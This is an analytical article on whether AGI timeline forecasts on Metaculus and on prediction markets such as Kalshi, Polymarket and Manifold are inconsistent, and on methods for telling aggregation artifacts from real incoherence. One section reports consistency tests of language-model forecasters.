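Prices can also differ between platforms. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms from 2018 to 2025. About 6% appeared on more than one platform, and prices for equivalent contracts differed by 2–4% on average, after allowing for trading costs. An arbitrageur can buy YES on one platform and NO on the other, but can't cancel one position against the other, so both tie up money until settlement.

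The contracts may also differ slightly. Kalshi and Polymarket have both offered contracts on New York's highest temperature, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport. Someone who bought YES on one platform and NO on the other could lose both bets.

Contracts on OpenAI's AGI announcements have a similar problem. Kalshi's rules, as reproduced in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, require verification from OpenAI itself. Polymarket's 2025 contract relied mainly on official information from OpenAI but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. The two platforms could therefore settle differently if an executive made an ambiguous remark. Manifold's traders use play money, so nobody can make a dollar profit by correcting differences between its prices and those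 on the other two platforms.

### Prices of AGI contracts

The Kalshi contracts have successive deadlines. Solflare's undated listing gave a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The probabilities rise with later deadlines, as they should. The missing date doesn't affect that comparison because all three come from the same listing, but it does rule out comparing the 15% with a price from another platform.

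Polymarket has a contract for the first of these deadlines. It stood at 12.0% around 3 June 2026, with a total trading volume of $78,000, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. The contract for 2025 attracted $358,000 from about 1,000 traders before it expired. For comparison, bets on one new OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, according to Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*.

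When YES cost 12 cents, a trader who was certain that OpenAI would make no announcement could buy NO for 88 cents and earn almost 14% in seven months. The interest lost by tying up that money, at 4% a year, explains only about two of the 12 cents. The rest could reflect a belief that an announcement was possible, or a lack of traders willing to bet against it in such a small market.

OpenAI announcing AGI is also a different event from AGI arriving. OpenAI could announce AGI based on a system that fails the tests in Metaculus's questions, or another lab could build a system that passes them while OpenAI announces nothing. The ordering constraint therefore doesn't apply between these contracts and the Metaculus questions.

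## Telling an artifact from real inconsistency

When two published AGI forecasts contradict each other, an analyst with access to the individual forecasts can find the reason by ruling out causes in turn:

1. Check that the definitions of the two questions make their forecasts comparable.
2. Write down the relation that the forecasts seem to break.
3. Work out whether the aggregation rule alone could break it.
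4. Recompute both aggregates from only the people who answered both questions, with equal weights and one rule.
5. Resample those people to see whether the remaining contradiction is larger than chance would produce.
6. Count the people whose own forecasts break the relation.

The order of these checks matters because recomputing aggregates is pointless if the questions are about different events, as is counting inconsistent people if consistent people can also violate the relation.

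### Comparing definitions

Badly specified questions are common. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, collected over 500 resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold. A language model screened them for clear resolution criteria and for titles that matched the full text, and only 242 passed.

Small differences in wording can shift a forecast by several percentage points. Metaculus now recommends the phrase "before 2030", which means before the first moment of 1 January 2030. Its older convention gave the same meaning to "by 2030", which many readers would take to include all of 2030. A forecaster who puts a 12% probability on AGI arriving in 2030 would give answers 12 percentage points apart under the two readings.

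If the definitions nearly match, the analyst can subtract a small allowance for loopholes. A two-point allowance would reduce a 15-point excess to 13 points.

### A relation that gap forecasts must satisfy

Ordering constraints and the requirement that probabilities sum to 100% are easy to write down. Questions about the gap between two events need more care, because even a coherent forecaster's median gap can be far from the difference between their median dates. For example, two invented forecasters in 2026 each give a one-third chance to each of three scenarios.

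| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and general AI, first scenario | 2028 and 2040 | 2028 and 2030 |
| Second scenario | 2035 and 2036 | 2027 and 2036 |
| Third scenario | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 and 2040 |
| Median dates | 2028 and 2036 | 2028 and 2036 |
| Median gap | 1 year | 9 years |

We can therefore tell very little from three medians about whether anyone is inconsistent. Quartiles allow a better test, because a coherent forecaster's median date for general AI can't be later than the upper quartile for weak AI plus the upper quartile of the gap. There is a 75% chance that weak AI arrives by its upper quartile and a 75% chance that the gap is no longer than its upper quartile, so there is at least a 50% chance of both. If both happen, general AI arrives by the sum of the two quartiles.

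The median date for general AI also can't be earlier than the lower quartile for weak AI plus the lower quartile of the gap between them. General AI can arrive before that date only if weak AI arrives before its lower quartile or the gap is shorter than its lower quartile. Each has a 25% chance, so the chance that general AI arrives before that date is at most 50%.

If the quartiles for weak AI are 2028 and 2032, and the quartiles for the gap between weak and general AI are one and six years, the median for general AI must fall between 2029 and 2038. This range is wide, so forecasts with a median outside it have a serious problem. This test applies only if the gap question uses the same two milestones as the date questions.

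### Which causes can break which relations

The table shows which apparent inconsistencies each cause can produce when every forecaster is consistent. The median and average columns assume that the same people answer every question, that each person's weight stays the same, and that the site uses one aggregation rule throughout.

| Relation | Median | Average | Recency weights | Different pools |
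|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harder milestone is no more probable than an easier one | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility sum to 100% | Yes, with three or more outcomes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The joint probability equals the product of the first event's probability and the conditional one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A date question and a yes/no question give the same probability | No | No | Yes | Yes |
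| The median gap equals the difference between the median dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A site that uses a median for one question and an average for another can break any of the five.

The two rows marked "No" for both the median and the average are the most useful for finding inconsistent people. If a harder milestone looks more probable than an easier one, or a date question disagrees with a yes/no question, the analyst can remove the recency weights, use the same forecasters for both questions, and see whether the contradiction remains. For exclusive outcomes, the analyst also has to replace medians with averages. For conditional forecasts, the analyst has to multiply each person's probability for the condition by their conditional probability, average the results, and compare that average with the average of the same people's direct forecasts for both events.

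### Recomputing with a common pool

Suppose six people forecast whether weak and general AI will arrive before 2031, on a site that averages probabilities with Metaculus's recency weights.

| | Weak AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20% | no answer |
| Jonas | 30% | 25% |
| Kira | 70% | 60% |
| Leo | 50% | 55% |
| Mona | 80% | 70% |
| Nils | no answer | 80% |

On the weak AI question, the forecasts from oldest to newest are Kira's, Mona's, Leo's, Jonas's and Ines's. On the general AI question, the order is Jonas, Leo, Kira, Mona and Nils. The newest forecasts are the sceptics' on the weak AI question and the optimists' on the general AI question.

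| Calculation | Weak AI | General AI | General minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, recency weights | 41% | 65% | +24 points |
| Only the four who answered both, recency weights | 52% | 58% | +6 points |
| The same four, equal weights | 57.5% | 52.5% | −5 points |

The contradiction disappears, so the pools and the weights caused it. How much each contributed depends on which the analyst removes first. Equalising the weights while keeping all six people reduces the excess from 24 points to 8, and dropping Ines and Nils then reduces it to −5. In that order the weights account for about 16 points, but in the table they account for 11.

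If an ordering violation survives this step, some people's own forecasts must be inconsistent, because averages and medians both keep milestones in order when every forecaster does. With averages, the size of the violation also gives the minimum share of such people. By the argument used on the AI Impacts survey, a 13-point excess requires inconsistent forecasts from at least 13% of the pool.

If the median forecast for general AI is higher than the one for weak AI, at least one person is inconsistent, but a larger gap doesn't mean that more people are. Suppose three people give weak AI 10%, 40% and 90%, and give general AI 10%, 80% and 90%. Only the second person is inconsistent, but the median for general AI is 40 points above the one for weak AI. The averages, 47% and 60%, are only 13 points apart.

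Recomputing the forecasts using only people who answered both questions helps find the cause of an apparent inconsistency, but it doesn't make the forecasts better than the published ones. Those people may follow AI more closely or be more careful than people who answered only one question, and dropping the others throws away information.

### Separating a violation from noise

The people who forecast are a sample of those who might have done so. To see how much the result depends on the sample, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which means drawing the same number of people at random from the common pool, allowing repeats, and recomputing both aggregates. After several thousand draws, the spread of the differences between the aggregates shows how stable the contradiction is.

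Each draw has to keep a person's two forecasts together. People who give a high probability to weak AI usually give a high one to general AI, so much of the noise cancels in the difference between the averages. If forecasts on each question have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.9, that difference has a standard error of 1.1 points for 100 people, compared with 3.5 points for two separate groups of 100.

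A surviving ordering violation means at least one person in the pool is inconsistent, even if the violation is small enough to be noise, because consistent individual forecasts could not produce it. The bootstrap shows whether another sample of similar people would probably produce the same violation or whether it depends on two or three individuals.

The analyst can separately test whether recency weighting explains a contradiction by shuffling the order of the forecasts on each question, but not their values. If random orders often produce a contradiction as large as the published one, the order in which people happened to update is enough to explain it. If they rarely do, the people who updated most recently have different views from the rest, perhaps because they were reacting to news.

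### Counting inconsistent people

In the example with six people, the recomputed averages are in the right order, but Leo still gives general AI a higher probability than weak AI. The contradiction between the averages was an artifact, but one of the four people who answered both questions is inconsistent. The analyst therefore has to check individual forecasts even when the averages are consistent.

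For date questions, this means comparing each person's two cumulative curves at several dates and ignoring tiny differences. Metaculus's programming interface (API) accepts a date forecast only if the cumulative probability rises by at least 0.005 percentage points in each of 200 steps, which spreads one percentage point over the range whatever the forecaster believes. It also requires a probability of at least 0.1% beyond an open bound. These requirements may make the curves cross by half a percentage point in the far tail.

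Someone's forecasts can also conflict because they updated one last week and the other in 2024, even if their beliefs were consistent on both days. If most of the violations disappear when the analyst counts only people who updated both forecasts on the same day, the main problem is that people neglected to update their forecasts. The remaining violations could be mistakes, or they could come from people who read the criteria differently. The only way to tell which is to ask the people or read their comments.

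### Measuring a violation by distance

Counting inconsistencies gives a one-point error the same weight as a 50-point one. Predd and colleagues instead measure how far a set of forecasts is from the nearest coherent set, called the coherent approximation. The distance is the sum of the squared changes needed to reach it.

In one of their examples, Chris gives 95% to an event *p*, 0% to an event *q* and 60% to both happening. But both happening can't be more likely than *q* happening. The nearest coherent forecasts leave *p* at 95% and move the other two to 30%, so the squared distance is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. When the probabilities of two milestones are in the wrong order, the nearest coherent pair puts both at the midpoint, so a person who gives weak AI 40% and general AI 60% would move to 50% for each.

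This repair always improves the total Brier score, a measure of squared error, whatever happens.

| Outcome | Squared error at 40% and 60% | Squared error at 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arrives in time | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Only weak AI arrives | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Both arrive | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Only general AI arrives | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The last outcome is impossible if general AI implies weak AI. If a loophole in the definitions allows it, the repair can make the forecasts worse, which is another reason to compare definitions first.

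The method also works when people skip questions. The analyst averages the answers to each question, then finds the nearest coherent set of probabilities, weighting each average by the number of people who answered. If 1,800 people give weak AI an average of 40% and 200 people give general AI an average of 46%, both move to 40.6%. The smaller group's average falls by 5.4 points, and the larger group's rises by 0.6.

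Finding the exact answer gets much harder as the number of linked events grows, because fully describing *n* yes/no events takes about 2ⁿ probabilities. Predd and colleagues instead repair small groups of related events in turn and repeat the process. On their largest data set, with 1,598 forecasts, this took about ten seconds on a mid-2000s computer, while an earlier method took hours. The result satisfies every relation within the groups but may break others.

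### Measuring a violation by guaranteed profit

Squared distance gives a two-point error the same weight at any probability, but a change from 50% to 52% is usually trivial, while a change from 1% to 3% triples the probability. Paleka and colleagues account for this by treating the forecasts as prices offered by an automated trader and measuring the violation as the largest profit someone could guarantee by trading against it.

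In their setup, payoffs follow a logarithmic rule. Someone who moves the price of an event from *a* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*a*) if it happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss. Suppose weak AI is priced at *a* and general AI at a higher price *b*. The arbitrageur moves both to a common price *p*.

1. If both arrive in time, the profit is ln(*p*/*a*) + ln(*p*/*b*).
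2. If neither does, the profit is ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)) + ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)).
3. If only weak AI does, the arbitrageur gains on both trades, so this case never sets the minimum.
4. The guaranteed profit is largest when the first two amounts are equal, which happens when the odds at *p* are the geometric mean of the odds at *a* and *b*.

The guaranteed profit is then

V = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

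| Weak AI | General AI | Squared distance | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0002 | 0.0055 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 11% | 0.005 | 0.057 |

The first two violations are equally large when measured by squared distance, but the second is about 14 times the first when measured by guaranteed profit. The better measure depends on how much small probabilities matter. For questions about extinction or AGI within a year, the difference between 1% and 3% may be the most important part of the forecast. But people also round small probabilities carelessly, and a profit-based measure magnifies that noise.

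Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the guaranteed profit reaches 0.01. That is the profit available against a forecaster who gives one party 50% and the other 60% in a two-party election, a total of 110%.

They also propose a frequentist metric, which compares a violation with the noise expected from a careful but imperfect forecaster. This hypothetical forecaster simulates the future many times and reports how often each event happens. With 100 simulations, the standard error is five points for an event with a 50% probability and one point for an event with a 1% probability. The metric measures how many standard deviations the forecasts are from what such a forecaster would give, adjusted so that the number of simulations doesn't matter. The 50% and 60% case again sets the threshold, so the two metrics' violation rates are comparable, but their values are not.

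### Repairing individuals or the aggregate

An analyst who wants to publish a coherent forecast can adjust each person's forecasts and then aggregate them, or aggregate first and adjust the result. Pettigrew asks when the two methods give the same result. In his example, Amira gives 50% to a flu pandemic in 2019 and 10% to no pandemic that year, while Benito gives 20% and 60%, so neither person's probabilities add up to 100%. Amira's forecasts have a weight of 0.4 and Benito's have 0.6.

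Repairing by squared distance adds the same amount to each of a person's probabilities. Amira moves to 70% and 30%, Benito moves to 30% and 70%, and their weighted average for a pandemic is 46%. Averaging first gives 32% and 40%, and adding 14 points to each also gives 46% for a pandemic. Pettigrew proves that averaging and squared-distance repair always give the same result in either order when the forecasts cover a set of exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen.

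Another common repair multiplies all of a person's probabilities by the same number so that they total 100%. With this method, the order of repairing and averaging can change the result. For Amira and Benito, repairing first gives 48% for a pandemic, while averaging first gives 44%. With geometric pooling instead of averaging, the order doesn't matter, so Pettigrew recommends choosing the pooling rule and the repair together.

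When forecasts have to satisfy an ordering constraint, repairing them by squared distance and then averaging can also give a different result from averaging first. In Predd and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob are coherent and Chris is not. Alice gives 75% to *p*, 20% to *q* and 10% to both, and Bob gives 60%, 10% and 10%. Repairing Chris's forecast and then averaging gives 20% for *q* and 17% for both. Averaging first gives 10% and 27%, and the repair then moves each to 18%.

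The reason is that consistent people have some slack. Alice gives *q* a probability ten points higher than that of both events together, and when the analyst averages first, this partly offsets Chris's error. In the earlier example with six people, slack hides Leo's mistake completely, because the averages of 57.5% and 52.5% need no repair. An analyst who wants to detect inconsistency should therefore repair individuals first. Repairing the aggregate is easier for an analyst who wants one coherent forecast and has many missing answers. If the site uses medians, it has to repair the aggregate in any case, since the medians of coherent forecasts may be incoherent.

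### How often people are inconsistent

Psychologists have often found that people, including experts, give a higher probability to two events happening together than to one of them alone. Chris makes this mistake, which is called the conjunction fallacy. Giving general AI a higher probability than weak AI has the same form.

Predd and colleagues analysed five panels in which each person forecast 34 events. Ten were simple and 24 were combinations of two, such as "*p* and not *q*". The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

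| Panel | People | Original forecasts | Each person repaired | Panel average | Repaired aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students on shares | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Students on economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball fans, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball fans, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
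| Houston homeowners on house prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repair leaves coherent forecasts unchanged, so the improvement from the third column to the fourth shows that every panel included people whose forecasts were incoherent. Repair reduced the error by 9% to 19%, which shows that the inconsistencies were substantial. The fact that the error fell rather than rose shows little beyond the presence of incoherence, because repair can't make the total score worse.

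These panels aren't a close match for Metaculus. Two of them did worse than someone who always said 50%, and the combined events were more confusing than a pair of AGI questions. The 2023 AI Impacts survey is a better guide to AGI forecasts. Its answers imply that at least about 30% of researchers would have broken the ordering constraint between tasks and occupations if asked about both, though that figure includes people who took the questions to be about different things.

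### How often language models are inconsistent

When a single language model answers each question once, there is no pool of forecasters and no aggregation, so any inconsistency comes from the model itself unless the questions are badly matched. Some of it may be random, because a model can answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next to the same question. If a system publishes the median of several runs, the problems with medians apply again.

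Paleka and colleagues generated sets of logically linked questions and asked models each question separately. The table shows how often the guaranteed profit reached the threshold for OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. Each check used 200 sets from forecasting sites and 300 from news articles.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event is no more probable than one it implies | 27% | 18% |
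| An event and its opposite total 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| The conditional forecast fits the joint forecast | 41% | 66% |
| The overall forecast fits the two conditional branches | 47% | 45% |

The ordering check has the lowest violation rate, but it is also the easiest to pass. If a model gives 20% to one event and 70% to a second event that the first implies, a ten-point error in either still leaves them in the right order. The same error would fail the other checks, which require an exact match. The probabilities of weak AI and general AI by a late date are similar, so a smaller error can reverse their order than for most pairs.

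These rates are for a model that much stronger ones have since replaced, so they may not describe current systems. Some violations could also come from errors in the questions, because a language model wrote the linked versions and another model call checked them.

The study also tested several other models, and those with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. The check of conditional against joint forecasts correlated most strongly with accuracy, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on those from news articles. The ordering check had correlations of only 0.51 and 0.21. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything would pass every check in the table except the one that compares conditional with joint forecasts.

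Paleka and colleagues built a system that generates questions related to the one it has to answer, forecasts them all, and adjusts the answers to remove any guaranteed profit from betting against them. With GPT-4o mini, this reduced violations of the consistency checks it targeted, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. This is compatible with the proof that such adjustments improve the Brier score, because the proof covers the total score over all the linked questions, while the system publishes only one of the adjusted answers, which can get worse.

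Researchers can measure consistency long before the outcome is known, so it is one of the few tests available for AGI forecasts. To measure it, Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of linked questions that resolve by 2028.

### What data Metaculus provides

Outsiders can do the first three steps on Metaculus, but the last three need each person's forecasts.

| Step | Data needed | Availability |
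|---|---|---|
| Compare definitions | Resolution criteria and fine print | Question pages and the API |
| Identify the relation | Both aggregates on the same day | The API, including past values |
| Check the aggregation rule | The method or the code | Public source code |
| Recompute with a common pool | Each person's latest forecast on both questions, with its time | Researchers can ask for it |
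| Resample | The same | The same |
| Count inconsistent people | The same | The same |

For date questions, the Metaculus API gives each aggregate as a full cumulative curve, so an analyst can compare two milestones at any date, not just at the quartiles. Metaculus also publishes a test database with its code, so an analyst can run the site's own aggregation on invented forecasts.

Analysts can also use the API to examine recency weights without individual data. It provides an "unweighted" aggregate, which counts all forecasts equally, and the "recency_weighted" one that Metaculus displays as the Community Prediction. If two milestones are in the wrong order in the weighted version but the right order in the unweighted one, the weights are enough to explain the reversal. If the order is wrong in both, the analyst still can't tell whether the cause is different forecaster pools or inconsistent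 individuals. The limit on reversals would help only if Metaculus published how much the pools overlap.

Members can download a question's data, including a file described as containing individual and aggregated forecasts. It isn't clear whether ordinary members receive other people's forecasts in that file. Only approved users can select particular forecasters or download a whole project.

Access to the aggregates may also depend on the type of account. Every API request needs a member's token. *Issue/4466/api access/manual testing* (lsabor, 2026), a draft change to Metaculus's code, includes tests of whether accounts with different permission levels can see the Community Prediction. The draft doesn't show which rules Metaculus finally adopted.

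Members can attach their latest forecast to a comment, so the comments provide a small public sample of individual forecasts. An analyst could look for people who did this on both questions at about the same time. People who explain their forecasts in public are probably more careful than average, so inconsistent forecasts are probably less common among them than in the whole pool.

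## The Metaculus AGI questions put to the tests

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is the best-known complaint about these numbers. At the time, Metaculus showed a median of 14 April 2026 for the first weakly general AI and 26 January 2031 for the first general AI, about 57 months later. The forecast for the time between a weak AGI and superintelligence was 25.82 months. The author asked whether the forecasts were inconsistent or the questions differed in some important way.

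The post probably dates from 2023 or 2024. In the second half of 2022, the general AI median moved between 2036 and 2043, much later than the date in the post. By November 2024, the page for casens's gap question showed a weak AI median of 2 October 2027.

The mismatch hasn't gone away since then.

| Reading | Weak AI | General AI | Difference | Gap question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | 14 Apr 2026 | 26 Jan 2031 | 57 months | 25.8 months |
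| Late 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 | 31 Jul 2032 | 57 months | 42.2 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 | 68 months | 32.8 months |
| October 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 8 Nov 2030 | 38 months | 28.1 months |

The forecast on the gap question has been lower than the difference between the general AI and weak AI medians every time, by 10 to 35 months. The discrepancy was probably even larger before the post. At one point, the general AI median was 2038, about 11 years after the weak AI median, while the gap forecast was about 10 months.

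### The replies to the post

One Metaculus member can do little to correct a contradiction, because even the newest forecast on the gap question carries less than 3% of the weight. One reply suggested that Metaculus had too few traders, with too little motivation, to remove arbitrage opportunities. The low motivation is plausible, but Metaculus has no traders.

Another person replied that each question may attract different forecasters with different ideas about AI, and that some may not know the other questions exist. Someone else said that it is hard to keep all of one's forecasts up to date. A fourth explanation was that the median of a difference needn't equal the difference of the medians, even if the same people answer all three questions and each of them is consistent.

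All of these could be true at once, and nobody in the discussion tried to work out how much each one contributes.

The author had also tried to check the definitions. They thought the gap question used the same definition of strong AI as the general AI question, but they couldn't tell which definition of weak AGI it used, since its title has only "(weak) AGI". Question 3479 is the obvious candidate, but a forecaster who doesn't check may start counting from whatever they think of as AGI. If people imagine a system that arrives ten months after the one in question 3479, their 28-month gap is 38 months when counted from question 3479, and the October 2026 mismatch disappears.

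The gap question's end point probably differs from that of the general AI question. In one Metaculus question, a superintelligent AI must be able to do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or learn to do it within seven days. The tasks include professional sport, psychotherapy and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If the gap question uses this definition, its end point is much harder to reach than the four tests for general AI, which makes the mismatch more puzzling.

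### Weak AI and general AI dates

General AI nearly implies weak AI, so the forecast dates for general AI should be no earlier than those for weak AI. Metaculus's October 2026 quartiles satisfy this ordering constraint, so there is no violation to explain.

The Metaculus forecasts are in the right order, with weak AI at least 25 percentage points more likely than general AI by both dates compared. The combined forecast for weak AI reaches 50% on 3 September 2027, when the one for general AI is still below 25%. It reaches 75% on 1 November 2029, when the one for general AI is below 50%. With about 1,800 forecasters on one question and 1,900 on the other, chance differences in who updated last give the gap between the aggregates a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to have made forecasts in the wrong order appear to be in the right one.

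Different pools of forecasters could have hidden a reversal. But if Metaculus averages probabilities, the limit on reversals means this could have happened on these dates only if the people who answered both questions hold less than 75% of the weight. Metaculus doesn't publish their share.

We can also infer little about individual forecasters from a correct aggregate. Suppose a third of the forecasters gave weak AI 100% and general AI 0% by September 2027. The other two thirds could each give general AI ten percentage points more than weak AI, and the averages would still be about 50% for weak AI and 25% for general AI. This pattern is implausible, but ruling it out would require each person's latest curves on both questions.

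Forecasts on a related pair of questions show a small violation that isn't visible in the medians. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between a weak AGI and the first "superintelligent oracle", presumably an AI that answers questions. A system that can do any human task should also be able to answer questions, so the oracle should come no later than superintelligence.

| October 2025 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
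|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months to a superintelligent oracle | 5.0 | 22.4 | 159 | 240 |
| Months to a superintelligent AI | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 | 332 |

The lower quartiles and the medians are in the right order, but the upper quartiles are not. At 135 months, the combined forecast is 75% for superintelligence and about 73% for the oracle, if the oracle curve rises smoothly between its published points. A two-point reversal is well within the noise for pools of this size. It could also come from the 92 or more people who answered only the superintelligence question, or from a definition of "oracle" that superintelligence doesn't satisfy.

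### The difference between the dates and the gap question

A single forecaster could hold all the October 2026 numbers without contradiction. The upper quartile is 1 November 2029 for weak AI and 117 months for the gap between weak AI and superintelligence, so a coherent forecaster's median date for superintelligence can be as late as August 2039. General AI has to come no later than superintelligence, and its median of November 2030 is almost nine years before that limit.

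To narrow the estimate, we have to assume how the date of weak AI and the length of the gap are related. If they are independent, and we fit lognormal distributions (lopsided curves) to the published quartiles of each, we can add the gap to the date and find the median date of superintelligence.

| Reading | General AI median, months after weak AI median | Superintelligence median on this assumption, months after weak AI median |
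|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 57 | 81 |
| October 2025 | 68 | 67 |
| October 2026 | 38 | 50 |

The October 2026 forecasts would put the median date for superintelligence at about November 2031, a year after the median for general AI. That is 22 months later than the date obtained by adding the median gap between weak AI and superintelligence, 28 months, to the median date for weak AI. The difference comes from the long upper tail of the gap forecast. Its upper quartile is more than four times its median, and in July 2025 the forecast on casens's question gave a 12.1% chance of a gap longer than 50 years. Such long gaps make the median date for superintelligence later but don't affect the median gap.

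The late 2024 numbers are just as consistent with each other. The October 2025 numbers are barely consistent, because they leave no time between general AI and superintelligence.

The date of weak AGI and the gap to superintelligence are probably not independent in the pooled forecast, because someone who is optimistic about AI probably expects both an early weak AGI and a short gap. If the two were perfectly aligned, the medians would add up, and superintelligence would have a median date of January 2030, ten months before general AI. The actual median is probably between January 2030 and November 2031, so the non-linearity of medians may explain all or only part of the October 2026 mismatch.

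Differences between the pools could easily explain the rest. Under recency weighting, the gap question can share at most about 70% of its weight with the weak AI question, and only if the same people made the newest forecasts on both in the same order. Differences in the pools and weights could therefore change any averaged probability by 30 percentage points or more. A 30-point shift at the middle of the gap forecast would move its median down to about six months or up to more than 117.

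Newcomers also seem to have affected the median on the gap question. It fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 29.9 in July 2025, while the number of forecasters rose from 283 to 320. If the 37 newcomers had also made the 37 newest forecasts, they would have held about two thirds of the weight, enough to move the median even if nobody else changed their forecast. Existing forecasters probably updated too, so the newcomers' share was smaller.

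Noise could also explain the mismatch. If half the forecasters on the gap question have a median between 14 and 56 months, the combined median has a standard error of about five months, and each of the two date medians has a standard error of at least that. The ten-month mismatch in October 2026 is a little more than one standard error, but the 35-month mismatch a year earlier is about four. Noise alone also wouldn't put the gap question's median below the difference between the date medians on all four occasions.

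Deciding between these explanations would require the individual answers of people who forecast on all three questions. Checking each person's median date for general AI against their own quartiles would catch only gross errors. To catch smaller ones, Metaculus would have to ask the same people for a joint forecast of the dates and ask which system they were counting from. Until then, the aggregates are compatible with every forecaster being coherent, and also with most of them never having compared their answers.

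### A date question and a yes/no question

The October 2026 list of AGI questions has no yes/no question about whether either AGI milestone will happen by a given date. The nearest ones are about different events. In October 2025, Metaculus gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim to have developed AGI that year, but that question, like the OpenAI contracts, is about an announcement.

The closest match is the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which stood at 29% at some point after it opened. According to its description, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025 when the market opened. That forecast implied a probability slightly above 50% by the end of 2025, at least 21 points higher than the market's.

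This comparison fails at the start of the procedure because the market resolves if industry experts agree that weak AGI has arrived, not if a system passes the four Metaculus tests. The traders also disagreed about what they were betting on. One bought NO because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system, both of which come from the Metaculus criteria, while another refused to bet because the market relied on industry experts. The 29% and the 18 October date come from different days, so AI news in between may have caused the market to fall. Manifold also has different participants and combines their views through a price. Any of these factors could account for the 21-point difference.

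Metaculus could create a proper pair by asking "Will the first general AI system arrive before 2030?" under the criteria of question 5121. The date question's October 2026 quartiles imply a probability of about 43%. If date questions use averages and yes/no questions use medians, the same people with the same beliefs could produce a yes/no forecast anywhere from 0% to 86%, although the middle of that range is much more likely than the ends.

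The other causes would widen the plausible range. With recency weights, a yes/no question with 75 forecasters has a standard error of about six percentage points. If asking for a probability instead of a year lowered the forecast by about 20 points, as it did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the yes/no forecast would fall from 43% to somewhere in the twenties.

A yes/no forecast of 25% would therefore not be evidence of inconsistency. To find inconsistency, an analyst would have to compare each person's yes/no probability with the value of their own cumulative curve at the end of 2029.

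### Uncorrected errors or unrelated numbers

Some readers think the mismatch is a real error nobody has bothered to correct. Metaculus members are almost all unpaid, and their defenders say they know about many contradictions on the site and could fix most of them if they had time. At one count, only 601 members had more than 1,000 points, and one member had earned exactly 1,000 by forecasting on six questions. The site has thousands of questions that need constant updating, and those with prize money or a place in the news get most of the attention. On this view, contradictions on the AGI pages are a sign of little effort, not of bad forecasters.

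Others think there may be nothing to correct, because nobody designed the questions so that their medians could be subtracted from one another. Three questions written at different times, with different end points and different forecasters, will produce inconsistent medians even if every forecaster is careful.

If the inconsistency comes from neglect, it should be much smaller among people who updated all three forecasts on the same day, and a tournament that paid for good forecasts on all three together should shrink it. If the inconsistency arises because the numbers don't combine, it should persist among careful forecasters too.

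The public record gives some support to each explanation. If gaps and dates are close to independent, the late 2024 and October 2026 figures can arise without any error. The earlier episode is much harder to explain that way. With general AI forecast for 2038, a coherent forecaster's upper quartiles for the weak AI date and for the gap would have had to add up to 2038 or later, yet the median gap was only ten months. Old or careless forecasts seem likely to have played a part then.

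### How far to trust the dates

Even if the linked questions were perfectly consistent, the forecast dates could still be wrong. People who rely on Metaculus for AGI timelines often say they would prefer a better source but don't have one. Critics reply that nobody has shown crowd forecasts to be valid over decades for an event that has never happened, and some think these forecasts do no better than a coin toss. That seems too harsh for broad comparisons, such as whether AGI is more likely within ten years or in the ten after that, but there is no track record to settle the matter.

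The evidence from resolved questions is mixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the Community Prediction as strongly calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But it expresses doubt that skill at short-term questions carries over to AGI, because superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. In one tally of only 13 resolved AI questions, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.254 a year before resolution, about the same as always answering 50%. On 334 questions about all subjects, it had a better score of 0.145.

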